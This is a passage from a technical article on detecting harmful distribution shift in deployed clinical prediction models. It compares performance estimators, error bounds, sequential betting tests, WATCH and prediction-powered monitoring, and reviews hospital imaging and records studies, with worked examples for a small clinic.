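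The performance estimates were unreliable under two simulated shifts. In one, the researchers added white bars to training images so that the bars usually accompanied fluid around the lungs, and the model learned to rely on them. When the bars no longer matched the diagnosis, the estimates fell along with the model's performance but remained too high. In the other, the researchers varied the share of patients with fluid, originally 38%, from 5% to 95%. Every method then performed poorly because a given model score no longer corresponded to the same risk of fluid.

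In the blood-marker example, the face-value estimate of the positive predictive value is still 25% after the label shift in every sample that contains a flagged patient, although the true figure is 11%. The estimate has no sampling error, so a narrow confidence interval would not be evidence that it is accurate.

Splitting the patients into groups also shrinks samples that are already small. With 12 flagged patients, an ATC estimate of 25% for the positive predictive value has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. Flühmann and colleagues used simulated test sets of 1,000 images each and reported averages over 50 such sets, so their results give little indication of how well the method would work on a single month of patients at a clinic.

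Researchers are still refining these estimators. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) calibrates confidence separately for each class. In one test on altered CIFAR-10 images, this cut the error of an ATC estimate from 17 percentage points to 8.5. For tabular records like the clinic's, *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for yes-or-no outcomes that can estimate any measure based on the confusion matrix. The method assumes covariate shift.

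### An upper limit from disagreement

A clinic may care more about how high the error could be than about the most likely error. Detectron and D3M use disagreement between models to raise an alarm. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) uses it to put an upper bound on the error. The *disagreement discrepancy* between two classifiers is their disagreement rate at the clinic minus their disagreement rate at the hospital. If one classifier is the deployed model and the other is the true rule, the discrepancy equals the rise in the model's error from the hospital to the clinic.

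The true rule is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier, the *critic*, to disagree with the model at the clinic but not at the hospital, much as Detectron does. The critic is a simple linear classifier that uses the deployed network's features or outputs. They assume that the true rule's discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error at the clinic is then at most

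hospital error + critic's discrepancy + √[ (n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T) ],

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of hospital and clinic patients used to measure the discrepancy. These should be patients on whom the critic did not train.

The assumption is plausible because the critic is trained to make the model look bad, while nobody chose the true rule for that purpose. It can still fail when a training method deliberately removes features that distinguish the two sites, since this leaves the critic little information to use. It also fails if the clinic's early treatment has changed the outcomes.

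Across 11 image datasets, excluding models trained to hide the difference between sites, the error limit computed from the model's outputs held for 99% of shifts at δ = 1%. ATC's estimate of the error was at least as high as the true error for only 30% of shifts. An unbiased estimate would be high enough about half the time, so ATC tends to be too optimistic. However, the limit was 15 percentage points from the true error on average, compared with 7 for ATC. For the excluded models, the limit held for only 75% of shifts.

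The last term in the formula makes the limit almost useless for a small clinic. With a very large hospital sample and δ = 1%, it adds 21 percentage points to the limit for 50 patients and 48 for ten. If the clinic uses 25 patients to train the critic and 25 to measure its discrepancy, the term is 30 points. With a hospital error of 10% and a discrepancy of 15%, the limit on the clinic's error would then be 55%. Reducing the term to five points would take about 920 patients for the measurement alone, and collecting them would take more than 18 months.

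The limit also depends on how well the critic is trained. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* proves that, with more than two classes, minimizing Rosenfeld and Garg's training loss can produce a critic that disagrees less than it could, which makes the limit look tighter than it should be. A corrected loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 comparisons, but with either loss the limit failed more often than promised when δ was small. Some of the models compared were trained to hide the difference between sites, which may explain some of the failures.

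### Testing only for change in the bad direction

Another approach changes the null hypothesis instead of estimating accuracy. An ordinary two-sample test can raise an alarm because the clinic's patients are easier to predict than the hospital's. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) proposes *D-SOS*, whose null hypothesis is that the new sample is not substantively worse than the reference sample. Medical researchers use similar tests to check that a new treatment is no worse than an old one.

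The analyst first gives every case a score, such as the model's uncertainty or an out-of-distribution score, where higher means worse. D-SOS then compares how many new and reference cases exceed each possible threshold, giving more weight to high thresholds, where the worrying cases are. Only an excess of high scores in the new sample counts as evidence of harm.

Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients normally have an uncertainty score above some threshold, so the hospital expects five such patients in a sample of 50. If it finds none, which would happen by chance only 0.5% of the time, a two-sided test reports a shift, but a one-sided test for an increase does not. If the hospital raises an alarm at ten or more, the false alarm rate is 2.5%, but this rule detects a doubling of the share to 20% only 56% of the time.

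Kamulete's demonstration uses the iris data, which has four measurements on each of 150 flowers from three species, and treats 50 of the flowers as the new sample. In one split, the new flowers were very typical because they came from the densest part of the data. An out-of-distribution score did not flag the sample, but the classifier's uncertainty did, because two of the species overlap in that region. A typical patient can therefore be hard to predict, and a clinic that wants to detect harm should choose a score that reflects how hard patients are to predict as well as how unusual they are.

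In another split, Kamulete drew the 50 flowers at random. A test based on a classifier trained to tell the samples apart gave a p-value of about 0.4%, while the other scores gave little evidence of a problem. Kamulete presents this as the kind of false alarm that D-SOS helps to avoid. This is weak evidence for the method, because nothing had shifted and any valid test will sometimes give a small p-value by chance.

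In D-SOS, "worse" means only a higher score. If complications become more common among patients about whom the model is confident, an uncertainty score won't reveal it. As with conformal p-values, the reference scores must come from patients the scoring model did not train on. Otherwise the test is invalid, according to the software manual, R-universe's *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*.

### Thirty altered versions of the same X-rays

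The methods so far assume that some measurable signal is linked to harm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested that link in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They applied two public chest X-ray classifiers, each trained on a different hospital collection, to images from a third. They altered the images in ten ways, including changing the brightness, blurring, rotating and blocking out the centre, each at three strengths, which gave 30 conditions. Because they had the diagnoses, they could measure how much each change hurt the predictions.

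Two monitors compared 200 reference images with 200 altered ones, using an approximation of MMD and a permutation test. The *feature monitor* used a 64-number summary of each network's 1,024 internal features. The *output monitor* used the logits for five diagnoses.

Badea and colleagues first built harmless changes, which altered a network's features but not its outputs. The last layer of each network multiplies the features by fixed weights and adds the results, so changes to different features can cancel out. For example, if an output were the sum of two features, raising one by a unit and lowering the other by a unit would leave it unchanged. With 1,024 features and only 18 outputs, the features can move in many directions without changing any output. The researchers moved them along one such direction by three distances in each of two networks. The outputs stayed the same to within rounding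 error in all six cases. The feature monitor raised an alarm every time, and the output monitor never did.

Across the image conditions, the feature monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output monitor 52%. Both raised alarms on unaltered images about 3% to 7% of the time, so false alarms explain little of the difference. In a typical condition, about 87% of the change in the features, measured by squared distance, was in directions that could not affect the five outputs.

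When Badea and colleagues shifted all five logits by a fixed amount, the output monitor raised an alarm in only three of six cases, while the feature monitor did so in five. The output monitor was therefore not simply a more selective version of the feature monitor.

They then checked which signals could predict the size of the harm. For each signal, they fitted a simple rule on nine kinds of alteration in one classifier and tested it on the tenth kind in the other classifier. Their main measure of harm was the rise in the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). They also measured falls in AUROC and in the *F1 score*, which combines the share of sick patients flagged with the share of flagged patients who are sick. In the table, lower values are better, and 1 means that the signal predicted harm no better than always guessing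 the average harm.

| Signal | Brier score | AUROC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in output probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD on output probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Average change in features | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD on features | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The average change in output probabilities was the best predictor of harm to the Brier score but much worse than a constant guess for the other two measures. This makes sense because the Brier score depends on the probabilities themselves, while AUROC depends only on how they rank patients. If a shift doubled every patient's estimated risk, the probabilities would be badly wrong but the ranking would stay the same.

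After correction for multiple comparisons, three signals predicted harm, as measured by the Brier score, better than both a constant guess and a guess based on the strength of the alteration. All three came from the model's outputs: the average change in logits, the average change in probabilities, and MMD on the probabilities. The results for AUROC and F1 were exploratory, but MMD on the probabilities beat the constant guess on every measure and did almost as well as the best feature signal for AUROC. A clinic that doesn't know which kind of harm to expect might reasonably prefer this signal.

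The study's plan required an average AUROC of at least 0.75 on the new images, but the two classifiers reached only 0.73 and 0.71. Badea and colleagues still used them, disclosed the change of plan and made no claims about clinical safety. They then repeated the work with two other networks, which reached 0.77 after their final layers were trained on images from the third collection. The harmless changes again set off the feature monitor in all six cases and the output monitor in none.

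The findings about harm were less stable. The average change in probabilities was again the best predictor of Brier harm, but this time the feature signals also beat the constant guess. The distinction between detecting a change and detecting harm therefore seems reliable, but the ranking of signals may depend on the model. All the shifts were artificial, and the clinic would take four months to collect a window of 200 images.

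### What each monitor misses

An output monitor doesn't react to changes that leave the model's predictions the same, which prevents many useless alarms, such as one raised because the clinic's laboratory reports an extra decimal place that the model doesn't use. But a change that doesn't affect the predictions can still matter to patients. Suppose the clinic often prescribes a drug that raises the risk of a complication, and the drug was so rare at the hospital that the model gives it no weight. The predicted risks stay the same while the true risks rise, so only a monitor that includes prescriptions could detect the change.

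The same can happen with a familiar group of patients whose disease the model often misses. Their risk scores look like those of healthy people, so the outputs may barely change as the group grows. A feature monitor can detect this change in the patient mix if its features include the relevant differences, but it will also detect harmless changes such as new scanners. When Badea and colleagues confined a change to directions that the monitor's 64-number summary did not capture, the monitor raised no alarms in six attempts.

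They recommend using both monitors but responding to them differently. If only the feature monitor raises an alarm, staff should check the equipment, the data processing and where the patients come from. Staff should withdraw or recalibrate the model only if the outputs, later diagnoses or a rule agreed in advance also point to harm. This is sensible for harmless equipment changes, but in the drug example it would leave a harmful model in use until complications appeared.

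Neither monitor can detect the early treatment that leaves the records unchanged. Outcomes would reveal it, and the clinic may not need many. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) substitutes predictions for most of the missing labels and corrects the resulting bias with a small labelled sample.

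## How should cases and labels that arrive slowly be monitored?

A clinic that checks its data repeatedly needs an *anytime-valid test*, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below a set limit however often the clinic checks. It uses each patient or outcome as it arrives and raises an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It can detect a large rise in errors within a few dozen labelled cases, but a small rise can take hundreds. Without labels, the limit on false alarms depends on an assumption that the clinic can't check.

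### Why repeating a fixed test goes wrong

Suppose the clinic compares each month's 50 patients with the hospital's at the 5% significance level. If nothing has shifted, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 months is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%.

Pooling all patients to date slows the rise in the false alarm rate but doesn't stop it, because each check shares most, but not all, of its data with the previous one. For a normally distributed average, ten equally spaced checks at the 5% level produce a false alarm about 19% of the time, and the rate approaches 100% as the checks continue. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this using a standard confidence bound with a permitted error rate of 10%. The bound stayed within that rate when they calculated it once, but soon exceeded it when they recalculated it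 as data came in.

With a Bonferroni correction for 30 checks, the clinic tests each at 0.17%. If it doesn't know how many checks it will make, it can use levels that shrink fast enough to add up to 5%. One such series starts at 3% and falls to 0.003% by the 30th check, when only a very large difference would raise the alarm. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, bounds corrected in this way were looser than an anytime-valid bound at every sample size tested.

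A sliding window can cause the opposite problem. In *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the latest 100 cases, moving the window forward one case at a time. They set the significance level at 0.1%, which would give a false alarm every 1,000 cases on average if the checks were independent. Because the checks overlapped so much, the average gap between false alarms was actually 11 times as long, and with a window of 500 it was 72 times as long. The detector is then much stricter than its users intended and misses more real shifts. A hospital with 50,000 records can avoid this by simulating many streams of its own patients and choosing the threshold that gives the false alarm frequency it wants.

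### How long should a window be?

A longer window gives a test more power but takes longer to fill with cases from after a shift. Suppose 50 patients arrive each month, and the share over 65 jumps from 40% to 60%. After one month, a test on the latest 50 patients detects the change 77% of the time. A test on the latest 200 detects it about 26% of the time, because three quarters of its patients arrived before the change. If the share rises only to 50%, the 200-patient test detects the change 78% of the time once its window is full, compared with 24% for the 50-patient test.

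In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs. They trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on others, where one network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Detection rates generally rose with window length, but they also depended on the statistical test. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, had a high detection rate even with 16 images, while a test based on Hellinger distance needed longer windows. These results don't count false alarms on unshifted windows, so part of a high detection rate could come from a lax threshold.

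The study's timings cover only the computation, not the time needed to fill a window, which depends on the application. At the clinic, filling a window would account for almost all of the delay, taking about ten days for 16 patients and nearly six weeks for 64.

### Testing by betting

A test based on betting needs no fixed window. Imagine a bettor who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the model is wrong for at most 5% of patients. After each error the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 5.75, and after each correct prediction by 0.75. If the error rate is exactly 5%, the average factor is

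0.05 × 5.75 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 1,

so the bettor gains nothing on average. If the error rate is lower, the bettor loses on average. Great wealth is therefore evidence against the hypothesis, and the clinic raises the alarm when wealth reaches 20.

Three errors among the first eight patients give a wealth of 5.75³ × 0.75⁵, or about 45, so the clinic will have raised the alarm by then. Two errors give only about 6, but if both occurred among the first three patients, wealth would already have passed 20 and raised the alarm.

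The false alarm rate can't exceed 5%, however long the betting continues. Suppose the bettor starts with 1 unit and stops on reaching 20. In a game that is fair or worse, no stopping rule can raise the average final wealth above 1. Wealth also can't become negative, so if more than one bettor in 20 reached 20 units, the average would exceed 1, which is impossible. The general result, *Ville's inequality*, is that the probability that wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. This bound covers every moment, so checking more often doesn't affect it.

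The size of the bet affects the delay. If the true error rate is 20%, the bet above raises the alarm after about 30 patients on average. If it is 10%, wealth tends to shrink and the alarm usually never comes, even though the error rate is double the limit. A more cautious bet, which doubles wealth after an error and multiplies it by 0.947 after a correct prediction, is better suited to a 10% error rate but takes roughly 160 patients to raise the alarm. A clinic that doesn't know the error rate can put half its money on each bet, and its total wealth will always be at least half of what the better bet alone would have produced.

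The same method works on inputs, which the clinic sees immediately. To detect a rise in the share of patients over 65 from 40%, the clinic could multiply wealth by 1.5 for each older patient and by 2/3 for each younger one. Since these factors cancel out, it can simply add one to a tally for each older patient, subtract one for each younger patient, and raise the alarm when the tally reaches eight. If the true share is 40%, the tally has a 3.9% chance of ever reaching eight. If the true share is 60%, the tally reaches eight after 40 patients on average, though sometimes after 70 or more. A one-sided test at a fixed sample size needs about 38 patients for 80% power, but the clinic can run it only once.

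A bettor can also lose so much before a shift begins that the alarm comes late. With two errors among the first 50 patients, the first bet leaves a wealth of about 0.00003. If the error rate then jumps to 20%, the alarm takes about 120 more patients instead of 30. The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure* avoids this by starting a new bet at every patient and adding up the wealth of all of them, so early losses don't reduce the wealth of later bets. Its guarantee is weaker, as *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains. A false alarm will come eventually, though with an alarm threshold of 1,000 the average time to one is at least 1,000 patients, or 20 months at the clinic.

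### Tracking errors against the hospital's record

The hospital's true error rate can only be estimated, and the clinic may accept a slightly higher one. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for both. Their null hypothesis is that the model's *risk*, its average loss, is no more than a tolerance ε above its risk in the training population. The loss can be any measure with an upper limit, so the clinic could count a missed complication as ten times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up.

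The method calculates an upper confidence bound U on the hospital's risk once, from held-out patients. After each new label, it updates a lower confidence bound L on the clinic's risk, and it raises the alarm when

L > U + ε.

The lower bound has to be valid at all times simultaneously. If it has a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, and the hospital's bound has a 2.5% chance of being too low, the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

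With few labels, a simple bound is very wide. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each loss lies between 0 and 1, gives a one-sided 95% margin of √(ln(20) / 2n), or 17 percentage points for n = 50 labels. If U is 6% and the tolerance is 5 points, the clinic would have to see 15 errors in 50 patients before raising the alarm. This margin is for a single check, and one that allowed continuous checking would be wider.

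When errors are rare, the losses vary little, so bounds that account for their variance are much tighter than Hoeffding-type bounds. If 50 patients were checked only once, an exact binomial test would need ten errors to raise the alarm instead of 15. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, anytime-valid bounds that account for variance, including one based on betting, raised the alarm after fewer cases than Hoeffding-type bounds.

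They also tested whether the method ignores harmless changes. They altered handwritten digits in several ways and set the alarm to tolerate a ten-point rise in the error rate. Only moving the digits off-centre consistently triggered the alarm, although this looks like the mildest change to a person. A test for any difference in the images could not have distinguished this change from the others.

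When the population keeps changing, the method tracks the *running risk*, the average since monitoring began, which can hide a recent deterioration. Suppose the model is wrong for 5% of its first 300 patients and for 20% after that. The running risk passes 10% only after another 150 patients, or three months, and allowing for statistical uncertainty makes the delay longer. Starting a new test at regular intervals shortens this lag but, again, causes occasional false alarms in the long run. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for one method of this kind, the expected delay is shorter when the rise in risk is larger.

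Late labels don't invalidate the guarantee, but the clinic should enter each patient in the test six months after the prediction, whatever happened. The clinic learns of a complication when it happens, perhaps in the second week, but it knows that a patient has had none only after six months. If it entered outcomes as they became known, nearly all the first ones would be complications, and the model would look far worse or better than it is. With the six-month wait, the first month's results are complete in month seven.

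### Replacing labels with predicted errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) avoids the wait for labels by training a second model to predict the size of the first model's error for each patient. This can be easier than predicting the outcome, since the second model only has to identify the groups on which the first does badly. Its estimates don't need to be accurate, as long as they are higher for patients with larger errors.

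The hospital uses labelled patients to choose two thresholds. A patient's true error counts as high if it exceeds the first, and the monitor flags a patient whose predicted error exceeds the second. The hospital looks for the pair that flags as many high-error patients as possible while keeping the share of flags that are wrong below a limit, such as 20%. At the clinic, the monitor tracks the share of patients it flags and subtracts the share of hospital patients it wrongly flagged, which gives a minimum estimate of the share of clinic patients with high errors. If it flags 25% of clinic patients and wrongly flagged 2% of hospital patients, it estimates that at least 23% of clinic patients have high errors. An anytime-valid lower bound on this figure then replaces the bound based on labels.

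The guarantee requires that the share of patients wrongly flagged be no higher at the clinic than at the hospital, on average over the monitoring period. This assumption could fail if the clinic had many patients who looked difficult but whom the model handled well. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic tests. Even when it holds, the guarantee protects only against false alarms. Like other methods that don't use labels, the monitor would still miss the effect of the clinic's early treatment.

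The method worked even with quite poor error predictions. On four tabular datasets, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but the monitor still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. These figures overstate how well both methods perform, because a shift counted as harmful only if the same method detected it when given the true errors.

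In a harder test, Amoukou and colleagues trained income models on 2014 US census data from individual states and applied them to other states and later years. The monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, and only 2% of its alarms were false. The simple average detected 1% of the shifts. The shifts began at case 3,300, and the monitor raised its alarm at case 3,727 on average. At the clinic, that delay of 427 cases would last more than eight months, slightly longer than the wait for the first labels.

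### Correcting guessed labels with a few true ones

A hospital may be able to label some cases but not all, for example when a radiologist has time to read one scan in 16. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines both kinds of case. A second model guesses labels for the unlabelled cases, and the true labels show how far the guesses distort the estimated risk. With full weight on the guesses, the estimate is

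risk on unlabelled cases using guessed labels + (risk on labelled cases using true labels − risk on the same cases using guessed labels).

Suppose the error rate estimated from guessed labels is 12% on the unlabelled scans. On the labelled scans, the estimate from guessed labels is 6%, but the true error rate is 10%. Adding this shortfall of four percentage points to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 16%.

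This estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, as long as the labelled cases come from the same population as the rest. If doctors followed up only the patients who looked ill, the correction would be wrong for everyone else.

Good guesses reduce the random variation in the estimate, but they also widen the range of values it can take, which loosens the confidence bound. The true loss lies between 0 and 1, whereas the corrected estimate for one step can range from −1 to 2. The method therefore helps only if the guesses are close enough to the true losses. It can adjust the weight on the guesses as it goes, using only past data so that the estimate stays unbiased.

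In the experiments, one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases arrived at each step. The first test gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs until the running risk exceeded the tolerance at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without labels never raised it. In the second test, a language model received questions that it couldn't answer, and its running risk exceeded the tolerance at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only monitor did so at about step 530.

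The guessed labels therefore shortened the delay by about a fifth in the first test and an eighth in the second. Better guesses shortened it more, and in the language model test the average time to alarm fell from 509 steps with the weakest labelling model to 450 with the strongest. These delays are for a permitted false alarm rate of 25%, much more lenient than the usual 5%, and a stricter limit would lengthen them.

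A delay of 160 steps means 160 true labels and 2,400 unlabelled cases. An imaging centre with 1,000 scans a day would collect these in under three days, while the clinic would need more than four years.

### What WATCH adds

The methods above measure harm directly. *Conformal test martingales*, an older family, work by betting on conformal p-values, which can also flag single unusual inputs. When they are used for monitoring, the score is usually the gap between the prediction and the true outcome, so labels are needed. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A bet on small p-values could multiply the bettor's wealth by 1.4 when p is 0.1 and by 0.6 when p is 0.9.

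Such a test raises the alarm at any lasting change, even a harmless one. If the clinic's patients become younger and easier to predict, for example, their scores change and the bettor grows rich. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to adapt to such changes. It runs a second bet on the inputs alone, and when that bet signals a change, WATCH trains a classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of patient has become and weights the reference cases accordingly. If only the mix of patients has changed and the weights are accurate, the p-values are evenly spread again and the main bet earns nothing.

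The two bets together also suggest the cause of an alarm. If both raise the alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for weighting to correct. If only the main bet does, the likely cause is concept shift. This diagnosis is risky with few patients, because the bet on inputs may not have had enough cases to detect a covariate shift. Having few patients also makes the weights inaccurate, which can cause an alarm when there is no harm.

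On data from a US survey of medical spending, a shift that did not make the predictions less reliable set off the ordinary martingale but not the weighted one. Both versions took about the same number of cases to detect concept shifts, so adapting did not slow detection. The table gives the average number of cases between a concept shift and the alarm. The tests in the first two columns allow a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Those in the last two are restarted and designed to run for an average of 20,000 cases before a false alarm.

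| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, restarted | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's method under the stricter guarantee, but with restarts its advantage was much smaller and disappeared on the bicycle data. WATCH is faster partly because it tests for any change in the scores, which is easier to detect than the increase in risk that the other method tests for.

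The false alarm guarantee also assumes that any shift depends on which cases came before but not on their order. Early versions of the paper left this condition out, and Prinster and colleagues later gave a three-case counterexample to the original theorem. The condition holds in the paper's experiments, so the correction doesn't affect them.

A more practical problem for a new clinic is that ordinary conformal martingales compare each case with earlier ones. If the sequence contains only clinic patients and the shift is present from the first one, there is no change for the test to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this with a shift that lowered accuracy by more than ten points. Even when 100 cases from the training population came first, most runs failed to detect the shift. WATCH helps by starting with labelled reference cases, but if it adds the clinic's patients to its reference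 set, they can gradually become the baseline.

### Matching the monitor to the shortage

For the move from hospital to clinic, comparing with a fixed standard is safer than comparing with recent cases. Where cases are scarce but outcomes arrive quickly, the clinic should bet on every labelled patient, which wastes no data and needs no window. The simple bet against a 5% error rate also suits a clinic with scarce reference data, since it requires only an agreed limit and no hospital records.

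When labels are scarce because they are expensive, as in imaging, the prediction-powered method makes sense if unlabelled cases are plentiful and staff choose at random which ones to label. Guessing labels is less useful when they are merely late. The clinic in the example could keep the tally of older patients from the first day and start betting on outcomes in month seven. An alarm from the tally would be a reason to review the records, but not to withdraw the model. Amoukou and colleagues' monitor could cover the months before outcomes arrive at a site with several hundred patients a month, but at 50 a month it would probably not detect a problem much sooner than the outcomes would.

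WATCH is better suited to a later stage, when the model has been working well at a site and staff want to know whether something has changed. By then the site has its own labelled cases to compare with, and a gradual change in its mix of patients is likely enough to justify a monitor that can adapt to it and avoid unnecessary alarms.

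## How well have shift detectors worked on hospital data?

Shift detectors have worked well on hospital data when the change was large, such as unreadable images or a new coding system, but they have often missed changes in patient mix. Their alarms have been only loosely related to drops in model performance. Most studies compared hundreds or thousands of cases at a time, and the reports from live systems don't measure how often a detector would miss a shift when given only 10 to 50 cases.

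### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The pandemic caused a natural shift in the data from March 2020, as hazy patches in both lungs went from uncommon to common and fewer people came in with other diseases.

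Kore and colleagues monitored a classifier that predicted 14 findings from each image. They repeatedly compared 500 images from one period of about 30 days with 500 from an earlier one, using an MMD test on the classifier's outputs combined with image features from an autoencoder. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's average AUROC hardly changed.

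Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to notice a change in the data, but the same result could mean that the alarm was unnecessary. It is hard to tell whether it was, because average AUROC was an insensitive measure here. The classifier had no category for COVID-19, so failing to identify it did not count as an error. Averaging over 14 findings can also hide a change in one of them. When the researchers varied the share of images from each hospital site, average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for some individual findings changed more.

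Kore and colleagues also simulated shifts by comparing 4,000 ordinary images with another 4,000, some of which they had replaced with images from a single group of patients. Replacing 5% with images of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to raise an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. They see a hint of inequity in this, since a detector might protect some groups better than others. Much of the gap is probably due to the groups' different starting shares. Young adults made up only 6% of patients, so the 5% replacement nearly doubled their share, to 11%. Patients over 65 were already 62%, and the 30% replacement raised their share only to 73%. Starting share can't be the whole explanation, because added inpatients were easier to detect than added outpatients, even though inpatients were the largest class of patients.

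Detection depended heavily on sample size. With 500 images, the test never detected an increase in the share of men, even when half the images were replacements. With 4,000 images, it detected the increase only once replacements reached 40%.

Trillium's dataset averages about 4,000 usable images a month. A hospital a tenth of its size would need ten months to collect that many, and a clinic that took 50 X-rays a month would need nearly seven years. Trillium could collect the 500 images used to detect COVID-19 in about four days, but the clinic would need ten months.

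For this particular shift, counting the men on the clinic's patient list would work better than testing the images. If half the patients were men at first, replacing 40% of the sample with men raises their share to 70%. A simple test on that count has 80% power with about 47 patients.

Such counts can also show when an accuracy check has become misleading. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that labels 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its mix of patients. If the model is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women, the sample gives an error rate of 11%. It will still give 11% if the population changes to 90% women, although the true rate will have risen to 19%.

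### Three detectors on retinal photographs

European law requires manufacturers to monitor medical devices after they go on sale. Koch and colleagues used 130,486 retinal photographs from California to test three detectors that manufacturers could use for this. They simulated all the shifts, most of them by drawing every new image from one subgroup, such as women, one ethnic group, patients with other eye diseases, or images of merely adequate quality.

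The first detector was a classifier two-sample test, and the second was an MMD test with a deep kernel. The table gives their power at the 5% significance level.

| Subgroup in the new images | Detector | 10 images | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other eye diseases | Classifier | 36% | 85% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Deep kernel | 11% | 31% | 26% | 40% | 79% | 100% |
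| One ethnic group | Classifier | 39% | 63% | 72% | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| | Deep kernel | 11% | 34% | 34% | 35% | 70% | 100% |
| Adequate quality only | Classifier | 14% | 29% | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| | Deep kernel | 8% | 11% | 12% | 15% | 15% | 42% |
| Women only | Classifier | 6% | 7% | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| | Deep kernel | 8% | 8% | 9% | 12% | 14% | 18% |

The results for 50 images don't show how the detectors would perform in a clinic's first month, because both had first trained on 1,000 images from the original population and 1,000 from the new one. A clinic collecting 50 images a month would need 20 months to gather the new ones. To detect the shift to women only, the classifier needed 30,000 training images, and even then it detected it 79% of the time with 500 test images.

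The third detector, BBSD with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, suits a small site better because it needs no training images from that site. With 100 images, it detected the shift to patients with other eye diseases every time. With about 50, it also detected a shift to images too poor for a doctor to interpret. But it missed the shift to women and the shift to Latin American patients, who were already the majority.

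The tests' power to detect a shift did not closely match how much the shift harmed the model's performance. The shift to patients with other eye diseases was among the easiest to detect, yet the model caught 82% of the cases needing referral in that group, compared with 66% overall. Its accuracy at grading the disease fell slightly, from 87% to 84%. The shift to women was the hardest to detect and almost harmless, since the model also caught 66% of cases among women. The shift to white patients was both harmful and easy to detect. The model caught only 54% of their cases, and the classifier test detected the shift every time with 500 images.

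### A change of diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, studied a natural shift in 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. In 2015 the hospital moved from the ICD-9 system of diagnosis codes to ICD-10, which has about five times as many. The researchers grouped both sets of codes into common chapters and measured how much each year's records differed from every other year's. The years still fell into two clusters, one before the change and one after.

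They then trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital and tested them on all 12 years. The models did best in years on the same side of the coding change as their training year. Clustering the years by model performance gave almost the same two groups as clustering them by the records alone, and the match was statistically significant for nearly every measure (Fisher exact test, p = 0.02 to 0.03).

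The link between the shift and the loss of performance is plausible, but those p-values overstate the evidence for it. The test treats the 12 years as independent, whereas both clusterings essentially split the timeline into two periods. If each split were placed at random, the two would fall within a year of each other about a quarter of the time. The dates are also uncertain by up to a year because the database disguises them to protect patients.

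This analysis described the shift after the fact and did not detect it as it happened, and it used data from about 20,000 admissions a year. Hospitals also don't need a detector to know when they change their codes. The useful finding for hospitals is that mapping old codes to new ones may not be enough to keep a model accurate.

### Retraining after an alarm

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, went further by using alarms to trigger retraining. They used records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals and a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. Their detector was an MMD test on the model's outputs.

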